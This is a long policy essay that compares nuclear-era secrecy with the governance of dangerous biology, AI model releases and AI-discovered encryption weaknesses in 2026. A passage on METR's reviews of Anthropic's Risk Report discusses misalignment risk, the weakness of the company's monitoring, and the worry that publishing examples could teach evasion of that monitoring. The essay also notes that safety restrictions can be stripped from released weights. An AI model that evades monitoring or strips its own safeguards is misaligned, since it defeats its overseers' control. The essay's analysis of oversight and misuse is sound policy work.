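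The arrangement solved several problems that had made the board's plan unworkable. An organisation outside government held the material and had money set aside to keep doing so. The editors of *Science* accepted the restriction in advance, and reviewers could lower the level of protection if the information became less dangerous. The people who needed the details were mostly screening specialists, and there were far fewer of them than health workers who might have needed the flu papers.

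Tiered access does not prevent rediscovery. Anyone who read the summary knew the weakness had existed, and others could use similar AI tools to look for more. The restriction was valuable mainly because it gave defenders a head start. It also gave reviewers some power over criticism, since a sceptic might need their permission to check the result. The 12–6 vote suggests that reviewers will sometimes disagree about what is too dangerous to release.

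### How far the nuclear comparison holds

The largest difference between the bomb and a dangerous pathogen is the material. Building a bomb took tonnes of uranium and huge factories, which spies could see and governments could count. Many dangerous microbes exist in nature, and although governments restrict access to the worst of them, microbes reproduce, so a laboratory could start with a sample too small to notice. A published result could therefore do more to help someone make a biological weapon than a published neutron count did to help build the bomb.

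Synthetic DNA is the nearest equivalent to uranium. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) of Sentinel Bio, which funds biosecurity projects, call it an outstanding chokepoint for controlling biotechnology. They want more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030. They also want it to be unclear which suppliers screen well, so that an attacker cannot tell which might let a dangerous order through. Even a policy of controlling materials therefore needs some secrecy, though about gaps in screening rather than about biology.

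The United States took a step in this direction on 5 November 2026 with a policy that will require scientists with federal funding to buy synthetic DNA, and the desktop machines that make it, from suppliers that screen orders. The deadlines for NIH grantees are July and October 2027. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) traces how screening grew out of voluntary arrangements among companies, and suggests that foreign suppliers may adopt American standards to keep their American customers.

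The controls are still much looser than those on uranium. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* points out that only Congress can extend the screening rules to people without federal funding. In *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), which relays a report from *Science*, Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology welcomes the policy but warns that its vague wording leaves loopholes. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins notes that it does not cover machines already in use and that scientists can alter DNA without ordering any. Drew Endy of Stanford doubts that the agency in charge has the money to carry it out.

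Biology also has many more laboratories capable of doing sensitive work than nuclear physics had in 1939. Weart found only two groups doing the key neutron experiment in March of that year. NSABB observed that both bird flu studies used well-known techniques and that laboratories around the world were likely to consider similar work. This weakens the case for withholding a result, since others can rediscover it more easily, and for relying on one country's funding rules, since scientists abroad need not follow them.

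Publication also has more defensive value in biology than in nuclear physics. Knowing how a virus changes may help a country choose a vaccine or notice an outbreak, whereas knowing how many neutrons carbon absorbs does not protect anyone from an atomic bomb. This is the best argument for openness in biology, though it does not apply equally to every detail. A health service can use the warning that H5N1 might spread between people without knowing how to make it do so. A country that can contain an outbreak quickly also faces less risk from what its scientists publish. In *Deterrence by Resilience*, Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026) treat preventing attacks as one task alongside detection, attribution, response and resilience.

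The risk of accidents gives biologists a reason to limit experiments even when they trust everyone involved. It also makes secrecy more dangerous. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a secret Soviet weapons plant at Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the government did not admit the truth until 1992. At Oak Ridge, secrecy had also left workers unaware of a danger they were handling, but that danger was confined to the plant. If a contagious microbe escaped, concealing the accident could keep people from acting in the first weeks, when they might still be able to stop it from spreading.

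Tacit knowledge, the practical skill that made bombs hard to copy from documents, matters in biology too. In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argued that weapons programs often failed because they could not organise and pass on such skill. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, trained scientists and access to the open literature, but its attempts to use anthrax and botulinum toxin in the early 1990s are not known to have killed anyone. This suggests that a published paper is less useful to an attacker than the NSABB minority feared.

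However, this protection is weaker for biology than it was for the bomb. Few people in 1945 had handled plutonium, and most of them worked for the same government. Many thousands of biologists now learn to handle viruses and bacteria in ordinary medical research, and commercial suppliers do some of the work that once required practice. A sensitive paper may be of little use to a novice but may save an experienced virologist a lot of time. Reviewers therefore need to consider how much it would help a trained biologist, not only whether an untrained person could follow it.

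## Artificial intelligence: publishing research and releasing models

Someone who copies an AI model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, needs only computers to run it, whereas a biologist who reads a paper about a dangerous virus still has to make the virus. AI developers therefore have more than papers to keep secret. They can withhold the research ideas behind a model, its weights, or what they know about its abilities, and the nuclear precedent applies differently to each.

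Developers can also sell access to a model without releasing its weights. Customers send requests to the developer's computers, so the developer can refuse dangerous ones and cut off the people who make them. Physicists could not control the use of a neutron measurement this way, because anyone could use it once it was published.

### GPT-2 and staged release

In February 2019 the AI developer OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write plausible text, but held back the weights of the largest version because it feared people would use it to mass-produce fake reviews, comments and news stories. Over the next nine months it released larger versions in stages, ending with the full model in November. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) explains that OpenAI presented this as an experiment in "responsible disclosure". In computer security, the term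 means telling those who can fix a weakness before telling the public.

Many AI researchers objected. *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research* (Whittlestone and Ovadya, 2019) cites Zachary Lipton, who suggested that withholding the model was either futile or a way to create hype. Richard Socher, chief scientist at the software company Salesforce, at first said such models were not dangerous. When his team published one, he accepted that they were dangerous but argued that researchers needed access to them to prepare defences. A team at the University of Washington built Grover, a model designed to write fake news, so that others could study the threat.

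Two master's students at Brown University made the most effective objection by building and publishing their own version of GPT-2. They wanted to show that a malicious group could do the same, so withholding the weights achieved nothing. The French physicists had made a similar argument in 1939, but the students proved theirs by experiment. Still, they needed about six months, and they could follow the method OpenAI had published while keeping the weights secret.

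Whittlestone and Ovadya traced the dispute to different views on how harmful misuse would be, whether restrictions would work, and how soon more dangerous systems would arrive. A researcher could think GPT-2 harmless and still support delaying its release as practice for a later model. They also warned that secrecy could concentrate power in a few rich laboratories, which might use the risk of misuse as an excuse to keep their advances secret.

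The leading companies later became much more secretive about their methods. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, its technical report left out the model's size, design, training data and training method. OpenAI cited both competition and safety, and outsiders could not tell which mattered more. In 1939, Szilard gave up credit when he withheld a paper, which made his fear more believable. But a company that withholds a training method keeps an advantage over its competitors, so its secrecy is weak evidence that the method is dangerous.

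### When publication helps attackers more than defenders

Most of the arguments about GPT-2 came from computer security, where publishing a weakness often helps people fix it. Shevlane and Dafoe asked whether that was also true of AI research. In their model, publication helps an attacker only if the attacker can use the knowledge and would not otherwise get it. The same two conditions apply to defenders, but an effective defence must also be possible, and there must be people to develop it and an affordable way to spread it.

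They concluded that publication makes the most difference to people in a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to use a result but not to discover it. A simple formula captures this. If *a* is the chance that an attacker could use a result, and *d* is the chance that the attacker would get it anyway, publication raises the chance of misuse by

*a* × (1 − *d*)

The table applies the formula to three kinds of attacker, using invented figures.

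| Attacker and what the developer publishes | Could use it | Would get it anyway | Increase in the chance of misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice, research paper | 2% | 0% | 2 points |
| Skilled criminal group, research paper | 60% | 10% | 54 points |
| State laboratory, research paper | 95% | 80% | 19 points |
| Novice, model weights | 50% | 0% | 50 points |
| Skilled criminal group, model weights | 95% | 5% | 90 points |
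| State laboratory, model weights | 100% | 80% | 20 points |

A paper helps the criminal group most, because the novice cannot use it and the state laboratory would probably reach the result on its own. Releasing the weights as well gives the state laboratory little more, but it helps the novice a great deal, because the novice no longer has to train a model. A developer might therefore reasonably publish a paper and withhold the weights, as OpenAI did at first.

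Whether publication helps attackers or defenders more varies by field. Programmers can often fix a software flaw within weeks and send the fix to every user over the internet. In 2003 a computer security researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys, and the only complete remedy was to stop using master keys. Locksmiths called the researcher irresponsible. Nuclear engineering is an extreme case. If scientists had published uranium enrichment methods in the 1960s, India and Pakistan could have used them to build bombs, but the methods would not have helped either country build better shelters.

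Shevlane and Dafoe thought AI research was often closer to the master key than to the software flaw, because AI can exploit social habits. In one case, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone, and nobody can quickly stop people from trusting a familiar voice. Software that detects AI output may help, but attackers can train their models to evade it. The Grover team found that after a detector had removed the fake articles it recognised, the rest were harder to catch unless the detector could be trained on many new examples.

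They tentatively concluded that publication would make misuse worse in a significant share of cases, and more often than in computer security. They did not measure that share and left out the economic and scientific benefits of openness. Their conclusion also depends on what people do with the model. When an AI system finds a flaw in a program, for example, the program's maker can repair it in the usual way.

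Their advice on rediscovery is more controversial. They told researchers to ignore the argument that someone else will soon publish the same result, and to ask "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" Under this rule, Joliot could not have justified publishing in 1939 by pointing to his competitors. But if only one laboratory follows the rule, it may give up credit or sales without keeping anything secret, as Columbia would have done if it had stayed silent after the French paper.

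### Ideas, weights and knowledge of abilities

Research ideas are the closest match to the physics papers of 1939. A new training method may take only a few pages to explain and save a rival a great deal of work. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that many groups could rebuild a model from a paper, but very few outside the research community could have had the original insight. Withholding the paper may therefore hold back criminals for a long time, but a well-funded foreign laboratory can look for the method on its own or try to steal it.

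Ord estimated that key nuclear ideas leaked within two months to two years. According to Hatz, Ord therefore rejects plans to postpone safety research until developers are about to build very powerful AI. He argues that even with security as tight as at Los Alamos, rivals would be close behind, and the leading developer would have little time to make its system safe.

Model weights have no good nuclear equivalent. A government that stole a bomb design still had to find uranium, build factories and train workers, whereas weights already contain the results of the developer's computing, data and practical skill. Suppose, with invented figures, that a rival needs four months to build a model once it knows the method. If the developer publishes the method, the delay is four months. If the developer keeps it secret and the rival takes a year to find it, the delay is 16 months. A spy who steals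 the method after two months cuts the delay to six months, and a spy who copies the finished weights removes it altogether, even if the rival never learns the method.

Someone who steals a large model still needs advanced chips to run it. Only a few companies make these chips, so governments have some control over who can use a stolen model at scale. But the chips are much easier to hide than uranium because they are not radioactive, and millions of legitimate users need them. Publishing a model's weights is even harder to undo than publishing a paper, because people can remove the model's safety restrictions and pass on the altered copy.

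Some developers publish their weights deliberately. By late 2026 the best models with downloadable weights were Chinese and some months behind the best American ones. An American company that withholds its weights may therefore delay public access to a comparable model by only those months. Defenders could still use that time to prepare, but one country's secrecy cannot extend it while developers elsewhere keep publishing.

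Knowledge of what a model can do resembles the largest nuclear secret, that a bomb was feasible. Companies disclose most of their models' abilities in order to sell them. But a company may discover a dangerous ability in private tests and have good reason to keep it secret, which also leaves the people who could prepare for the danger unaware of it.

### What companies tell outsiders

By 2026 the largest developers were using several levels of access. The Brennan Center (2026) describes Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 as the publicly accessible version of a model called Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also had a redacted public version and a fuller internal one. The report assessed whether the company's models might cause catastrophes, and counted the security of their weights among the company's safeguards.

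In October 2026 three researchers at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, showed how much the difference between the versions could matter. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the company's claim after reading the internal version. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, catastrophic harm from misalignment (models acting on aims their developers did not intend) was unlikely. The reviewers' best guess was that this was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

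After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, the reviewers thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Bernal and Polanyi had argued that secrecy protects mistakes from criticism, and here the omissions made the company's assessment of its own safeguards look better. Publishing such examples might teach people how to evade the monitoring, which is a reason to show them to independent reviewers rather than keep them inside the company.

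The review also depended on the company's cooperation. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication, though it made no redactions and the reviewers did not change any conclusions. If Anthropic had vetoed publication, the public might never have learned that the withheld examples mattered.

A second review in November had better terms. Anthropic gave the reviewers a private version of its report and extensive other data, and kept the right to redact non-public information. But METR could say whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any finding depended heavily on the redacted material. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up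 AI research. Under this form of tiered access, readers cannot see the secret evidence but can learn how much the conclusions depend on it.

### Calls for an AI Manhattan Project

Some people want the US government to do more than review private models. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to develop artificial general intelligence, or AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Earlier that year Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in the essay series *Situational Awareness* that AI companies could not protect their weights and methods from China, and that the government would eventually have to take charge of AI development.

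The best argument for such a project is security. A government can vet staff, investigate spies and guard buildings in ways that companies cannot. In December 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes and protects government communications, said that foreign intelligence services were "actively targeting" AI labs' "models, research, and people" (Lotz, 2026, *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*). But the original Manhattan Project failed to keep out Soviet spies, which weakens this argument.

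The Manhattan Project also had the advantage that its enemies did not know what it was doing. China already knows that American companies are trying to build more powerful AI, and a national project would make the competition more obvious. Hatz describes a proposal by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, who expect a form of deterrence in which rival powers threaten to attack one another's AI infrastructure to stop any of them from gaining a decisive lead. If they are right, a country that announces such a project might provoke sabotage before it finishes. Supporters of a national project can answer that a private company close to the same goal would face the same threat with worse protection.

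Another strategic objection is that a race can make developers careless. Hatz cites a model by Stafford and colleagues in which closely matched competitors are especially dangerous. In the model, spending on safety can increase the overall risk by encouraging developers to release less mature systems. A project that pulled far ahead might avoid this problem, but if Ord is right about leaks, it would have difficulty keeping its lead.

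There is also the practical objection that AI is not a single weapon. Businesses use the same models for programming, translation and research, whereas the Manhattan Project had one customer and one main product. If the government took over the leading laboratories, it would have to either run a large commercial service or cut off the customers who pay for much of the work. A narrower project could avoid this choice by building secure facilities for the most dangerous research and leaving the rest to companies.

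### Classifying AI research

*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examines whether the United States could classify AI research as it classifies nuclear weapons research. Under an AI version of Restricted Data, the "born secret" nuclear category, government agencies could designate sensitive kinds of research, and publishing such research would carry the same penalties as publishing other classified information. Mark and Scher consider the policy sound in principle but expect serious legal problems.

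Much of the trouble comes from the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged export rules that required a licence to publish an encryption program. A federal court agreed that the program was a form of speech, since researchers could read and discuss it. The appeals court did not extend this finding to object code, the version a machine runs. Neither decision binds other courts. Mark and Scher nevertheless infer that the Constitution probably protects training algorithms, which engineers write and discuss, but probably not weights, which nobody can read in that way.

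If they are right, the government would have less legal power over ideas, which are hard to contain anyway, than over model weights, where secrecy can achieve more. This favours restricting the release of particular models rather than classifying research.

An order against publishing research would be a prior restraint, like the 1979 injunction against *The Progressive*. Mark and Scher take their test from the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, in which newspapers won the right to publish secret documents about the Vietnam War. The government would have to show that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". In 1979 it could point to the destruction hydrogen bombs had caused in tests. Mark and Scher wrote in September 2025 that nobody had demonstrated comparable destruction by AI. In 2026 AI models found weaknesses in encryption, which are more concrete evidence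 of danger, but they would justify withholding those findings, not AI research in general.

The government would have an easier case for restricting models. In 2010 the Supreme Court upheld a ban on teaching conflict resolution and law to designated terrorist groups, without requiring proof that the groups were about to attack. Mark and Scher think a court might similarly accept limits on releasing a model that could help people make biological weapons. They are less confident that a court would accept limits based on more speculative dangers, such as developers losing control of an AI system.

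Congress would also have to pass a new law, because recent Supreme Court decisions require its clear authorisation before an agency can decide questions of great economic or political importance. The Defense Production Act, which a president might otherwise try to use, is meant to secure supplies for national defence, not to keep products off the market.

Even with a new law, the usual procedure for making rules could be too slow. White House officials can take up to 90 days to review a draft, the public typically has 30 to 60 days to comment, and a final review can take another 90. That adds up to as much as 240 days, not counting the time to write the rule. An agency could easily finish defining dangerous research after developers had moved on to another method. Congress could exempt the agency from these steps, but companies would have less chance to point out mistakes.

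Secrecy would be harder to enforce than it was for nuclear research, because an AI researcher can test some ideas on an ordinary computer and send them abroad in seconds. Mark and Scher point to Jack Teixeira, an American airman who leaked secret military documents that circulated in online chat rooms in 2023. Prosecuting a leak can also reveal more of the secret in court.

The law would also have to define what counts as dangerous. A design for a hydrogen bomb has few peaceful uses, but a better way to train AI may improve both medical software and cyberattacks. A broad definition would put much of the industry under secrecy rules, while a narrow one would miss unforeseen discoveries. Supporters of classification can point to 1954, when Congress loosened the Atomic Energy Act so that industry could use research for nuclear power while weapon designs stayed secret. That compromise worked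 because power stations and weapons needed somewhat different knowledge. It is less clear that anyone could divide AI research this way.

### How the US government reviewed models in 2026

In 2026 the US government began to influence which models companies released, though it did not classify any research. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order asking developers to give officials up to 30 days' access to their most advanced models before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*). The order called this a "voluntary framework" and disclaimed any licensing requirement. Just Security argued that Trump could not lawfully have imposed one without existing legal authority or a new law.

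Ten days later the Commerce Department used a different power, applying export controls to Anthropic's models. The Brennan Center called the result a "chaotic federal ban" on foreigners using Claude Fable 5. Anthropic had to withdraw its two most advanced models and restored them on 1 July, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026). The Dutch government had also used export law to control Fouchier's bird flu paper, and in both cases officials did so because they had no law designed for the purpose.

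The withdrawal was possible only because Anthropic ran the models on computers it controlled. If it had published the weights, the government could not have recalled them. Officials therefore have a reason to prefer models whose weights companies keep private. For the same reason, a mistaken restriction is easier to reverse than a mistaken release.

Later that month OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small number of organisations that the government had vetted. RANE (2026), a risk analysis firm, reported that OpenAI did this under pressure from the administration and did not want such a process to become "the long-term default". RANE warned that the restrictions could slow American innovation and help Chinese competitors.

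Critics with very different politics agreed that the arrangement was voluntary only in name. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) described it as an involuntary system of preapproval, and the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reached much the same conclusion. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* was harsher, calling the system arbitrary and suggesting that officials were punishing Anthropic for an earlier dispute over military use of its models. It noted that Anthropic wanted the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but not in this way.

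The James Madison Institute warned more generally that officials who can block a company's revenue can demand concessions unrelated to safety, including limits on the content a model may produce. Groves had used security rules against his critics, so the concern has a precedent. The best reply is that companies also have a strong interest in the outcome, and that without such official power, nobody outside them could stop a dangerous release.

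The administration finished its framework in August but did not publish it (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). That month the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models but did not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). In October Conner still could not determine which models the framework covered or whether companies could share them with other governments.

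*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported on 6 December that the NSA was examining unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and sometimes delaying them. VandeHei wrote that the administration had rejected or pulled back several models and compared this to "a secret regulatory regime", but did not name the models or say how officials had judged them. Two days later the NSA told Axios that it was "not slowing down advances in technology" and was helping companies protect themselves. The statement, as Lotz quoted it, did not say whether the agency had blocked any model.

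Officials have good reasons to keep some of this review secret. If they announced that a model had failed because of a particular ability, foreign laboratories would learn that the ability was possible and worth pursuing. VandeHei also writes that the NSA is the only federal agency with the skills and staff to test the best models thoroughly. But officials could publish the rules, the number of models they had delayed and a way to appeal without revealing any dangerous ability. Until they do, outsiders cannot tell whether the reviewers are too strict, too lenient or unfair to particular companies. Breit's committee did not publish a count of the papers it withheld either, but physicists had set it up themselves and could see how it worked.

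### Using the nuclear analogy

Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, covering the early development of nuclear technology, international security, international institutions, and domestic safety regulation. Scholars tended to agree that competition over AI as a whole is not an arms race, because AI has so many civilian uses, although there may be an arms race in military AI.

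Hatz argues that comparing AI with nuclear technology can be useful even where the two differ. For example, many writers have proposed an international agency for AI modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors monitor nuclear materials. Critics reply that inspectors cannot account for software as they can for uranium. Several scholars have therefore proposed controlling advanced chips instead, and one of them, Mauricio Baker, thinks this could make checking an AI treaty about as manageable as checking past nuclear agreements.

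The review cannot show how often the analogy misleads. Hatz included only works that tried to draw lessons from the nuclear case, and excluded those that discussed the analogy without studying nuclear history or theory in enough depth. Writers who thought the comparison worthless were therefore less likely to be included.

The table compares the conditions that most affect whether secrecy is possible and useful.

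| Condition | Nuclear weapons | Artificial intelligence | How alike they are |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actors | A few university laboratories, then secret government projects | Private companies in competing countries, with growing government involvement | Few groups do the most advanced work in either field, but AI companies answer to investors and customers |
| Physical inputs | Uranium, reactors and separation plants | Advanced chips, data centres and electricity | Both need scarce equipment, but chips are harder to detect and have many ordinary uses |
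| Copying | A design does not supply the material or the skill to build a bomb | A copy of the weights is a working model | Research ideas can leak in both fields, but weights have no nuclear equivalent |
| Commerce | No open market for bombs, and nuclear power came later | Companies sell access to the same models that may be dangerous | Very different: AI companies gain by hiding their methods and by advertising what their models can do |
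| Defence | Knowing how to build a bomb gives almost no protection against one | Developers can repair many software flaws, but social habits are harder to change | Alike where no defence exists, and different where a warning lets people repair a weakness |

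## Encryption: weaknesses found by AI models in 2026

In 2026, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. They told the US government and kept their methods secret. This is the closest recent parallel to the spring of 1939, when two laboratories had to decide how much of a frightening result to publish. The companies had more experience to draw on than Szilard and Joliot did, because cryptographers had argued about secrecy since the 1970s and mostly favoured publication.

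### Why cryptographers publish weaknesses

Public-key encryption lets two strangers exchange secrets over the internet without first meeting to agree on a key. It depends on calculations that are easy to do but very hard to reverse. RSA, one of the oldest public-key systems, relies on multiplying two large prime numbers. A computer can do this almost instantly, but an ordinary computer would need trillions of years to recover the primes from their product, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It*.

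That figure assumes that nobody finds a faster method, and no proof rules one out. People trust RSA because skilled mathematicians have tried for decades and failed to break it. If only a cipher's designers have examined it, users can't tell whether it is secure. Cryptographers therefore publish both their designs and the attacks that succeed. Since the nineteenth century they have tried to build systems that stay secure even if the enemy knows everything except the key.

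Outsiders have also caught mistakes that officials missed. In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip, an encryption device for which government agencies would hold spare keys. Castro (2026) recounts in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research* that the computer scientist Matt Blaze found a serious flaw in the chip, and that the administration eventually dropped the plan.

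Publishing an attack on an encryption system is usually less dangerous than it sounds. Schneier (2026), in *Will AI Break Cryptography This Week?*, points out that a result can astonish cryptographers and still be far from letting anyone read encrypted messages. Designers expect attacks to improve, so they leave a margin of safety. If a published attack reduces that margin, users learn of it while they still have time to move to another system. The atomic bomb was different because a vulnerable city could not be replaced.

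But replacing an encryption system protects only future messages. A spy who recorded the old ones can read them once a practical attack exists, and some of them will still be sensitive.

### The dispute of 1977 to 1982

The NSA, the US government's code-breaking agency, had little competition from universities until the 1970s. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published the idea of public-key encryption, and other academics quickly took up the subject. In July 1977 Joseph Meyer, an NSA employee, warned a professional society of engineers that publishing such work might break the law on arms exports. He wrote as a private member, and the agency said he had acted on his own. Stanford's lawyers still advised Hellman to present two students' papers himself at a conference that October, because the university could defend a professor more easily than a student.

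In 1978 the US government imposed a secrecy order on a patent application by George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin. Davida had not asked for secrecy, as Szilard had when he patented the chain reaction, and the government withdrew the order after protests. Bobby Inman, the NSA's director, suggested giving the agency powers over cryptography like those the Energy Department held over nuclear research, which would have extended the idea of "born secret" knowledge to a branch of mathematics.

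The two sides settled on a much milder arrangement. The American Council on Education convened a study group of academics and an NSA representative, which recommended in 1981 that authors voluntarily send papers on cryptography to the agency before publication. The agency could ask for changes, but authors could refuse. Davida, a member of the group, dissented because he thought even voluntary restraint was unnecessary. Inman urged other sciences to accept similar reviews in January 1982, but that autumn a National Academy of Sciences panel argued that the country gained more security from staying ahead than from restricting university research.

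The arrangement resembled Breit's committee of 1940, in which physicists judged their colleagues' papers. Unlike those physicists, though, the NSA had its own reasons to want some weaknesses kept quiet. Castro cites a later example of the same conflict of interest, in which the NSA secretly influenced a public standard for generating encryption keys. The standards agency withdrew the method after leaked documents exposed this in 2013.

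Cryptographic secrets from the 1970s lasted for very different lengths of time. Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at Britain's code-breaking agency, devised a system equivalent to RSA in 1973, and three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology independently found and published it four years later. IBM discovered a powerful general method of attacking ciphers by 1974 and kept it secret after talking to the NSA, and academics did not publish it until about 1990. These gaps are a poor basis for estimating how long a secret would last in 2026, when AI models could do much of the work of searching for such methods.

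### Google's zero-knowledge announcement

In 1994 Peter Shor discovered that a quantum computer, which uses quantum physics to speed up certain calculations, could break public-key systems such as RSA. No existing quantum computer is powerful enough to do this, but in March 2026 Google warned that cryptography needed to be ready by 2029 for one that is, according to Semafor's *Cryptography must prepare for quantum computing, Google warns*.

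At the end of that month, Google researchers announced a way to run Shor's method with fewer computing resources against elliptic-curve encryption, another widely used public-key system. They withheld the circuit, the list of operations the quantum computer would carry out, and instead published a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a result exists without revealing it.

For example, a colour-blind man has two balls, one red and one green, that look identical to him. A friend wants to convince him that they differ without telling him which is red. The man hides the balls behind his back, swaps them or leaves them as they were, and shows them again. The friend then says whether he swapped them. A friend who was guessing would be right half the time, so the chance of 20 correct answers in a row would be 1 in 2<sup>20</sup>, or about one in a million. After 20 correct answers, the man is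 convinced that the balls differ, but still can't tell which one is red.

In Google's proof, a public program took the secret circuit as input, ran 9,024 tests on it, and checked that its size stayed within stated limits. Anyone could then verify, without repeated questions, that the program had run correctly and accepted the circuit. One reader of Aaronson's *Quantum computing bombshells that are not April Fools* objected that Google had shown only a digital fingerprint of an unknown circuit, but withdrew the objection once others explained that the program had tested the circuit itself.

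Scott Aaronson, who studies quantum computing at the University of Texas at Austin, had never seen anyone announce a new mathematical result this way. He doubted that withholding the circuit would help much, because other groups might soon find it once they knew it existed. Another reader supported him with a 2017 case in which researchers announced an attack but held back the details, and someone else worked out the attack within a week.

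Google's decision reminded Aaronson of Frisch and Peierls, who did not publish their 1940 bomb calculation, although physicists had published openly on fission the year before. Their calculation cut the estimated critical mass from tons to pounds, and estimates of the quantum computer needed to break encryption have also fallen sharply. In the same week as Google's announcement, a group at the California Institute of Technology estimated that 25,000 physical qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, might be enough to break the signatures that protect Bitcoin, down from millions in the best estimates a year earlier.

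The cryptographers and security experts Aaronson most respected rejected the analogy. They told him that their field had decades of experience with such findings and that "the answer is that you publish". They added that perhaps people who still used vulnerable systems needed frightening. Their answer is convincing for an attack that requires a machine nobody has built, because publishing the circuit would give an attacker little immediate help and might persuade a bank to start replacing its systems. A British reader of Frisch and Peierls in 1940 could have taken no comparable precaution.

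### What the AI companies found

The next findings came from the companies' unreleased AI models. VandeHei reports that, starting in the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google privately told the government that they were progressing much faster than expected on mathematics relevant to encryption. They had not broken encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

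The first result made public was a different one, which Anthropic published on 30 November. It came from AI-assisted research on lattices, the mathematical structures behind several systems meant to resist quantum computers. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) explains that the new attack would need a quantum computer of astronomical size to threaten systems in use. Anthropic was meanwhile withholding other findings that worried the government more.

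On 2 December the NSA told operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. The agency explained that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some systems "currently in use" (Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). Eight large technology companies supported the call. The same day, the NSA and other agencies said there was no "immediate and widespread threat", according to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026).

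Even security experts struggled to tell how serious the problem was, and Bitcoin's price fell sharply. The chief technical officer of the British cyber agency, which the NSA had briefed, said the discovery was new and "valid" but posed no immediate threat (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*).

In a joint statement that Anthropic (2026) published on 5 December, the two companies wrote that their researchers had "separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet" while testing unreleased models. The companies said they had promptly told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery. They added that the weaknesses did not affect the government's post-quantum standards and were unrelated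 to the lattice papers.

### Why warn people without giving the method

A simple model shows how much a warning can achieve on its own. Suppose users will finish replacing a weak system in *m* years, an attacker will have a working attack in *a* years, and messages must stay secret for *s* years. If the attacker records everything, the messages at risk are those sent between *a* − *s* and *m* years from now. The length of that period is

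*m* + *s* − *a*

The table uses invented figures for a weakness that ordinary computers could exploit, with messages that must stay secret for five years.

| What the discoverers do | Years until users switch | Years until an attack works | Years of messages at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell nobody | 8 | 6 | 7 |
| Announce the weakness but withhold the method | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| Publish the method | 1.5 | 1 | 5.5 |

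In this example, the warning lets attackers break the encryption a year sooner, because it gives them a reason to look for the weakness, but it makes users switch six years sooner. Publishing the method makes users switch only slightly sooner than the warning does, but it lets attackers succeed much sooner. People have already sent most of the messages that publishing it puts at risk.

Publishing the method becomes the better choice if the attack needs a quantum computer that won't exist for five years. It then leaves 1.5 years of messages at risk, compared with 2 years for a warning that omits the method. The cryptographers who told Aaronson to publish in the spring could therefore support withholding the methods found later that year without contradicting themselves.

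This defence of the companies depends on whether ordinary computers could exploit the weaknesses, which neither company has said. Filippo Valsorda, a cryptography engineer quoted by Tsai, inferred that ordinary computers could, because the NSA had described the companies' discoveries as a threat alongside quantum computers and had not mentioned any major advance in building those machines.

### The reported pause

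Weeks before its public warning, the NSA reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team that coordinated with the agency. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) attributes this to people who spoke to The New York Times. *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (Geo News, 2026), a Reuters report, cites sources who said Anthropic's work had been on hold since October and Google's since November. VandeHei was less sure that every company had complied.

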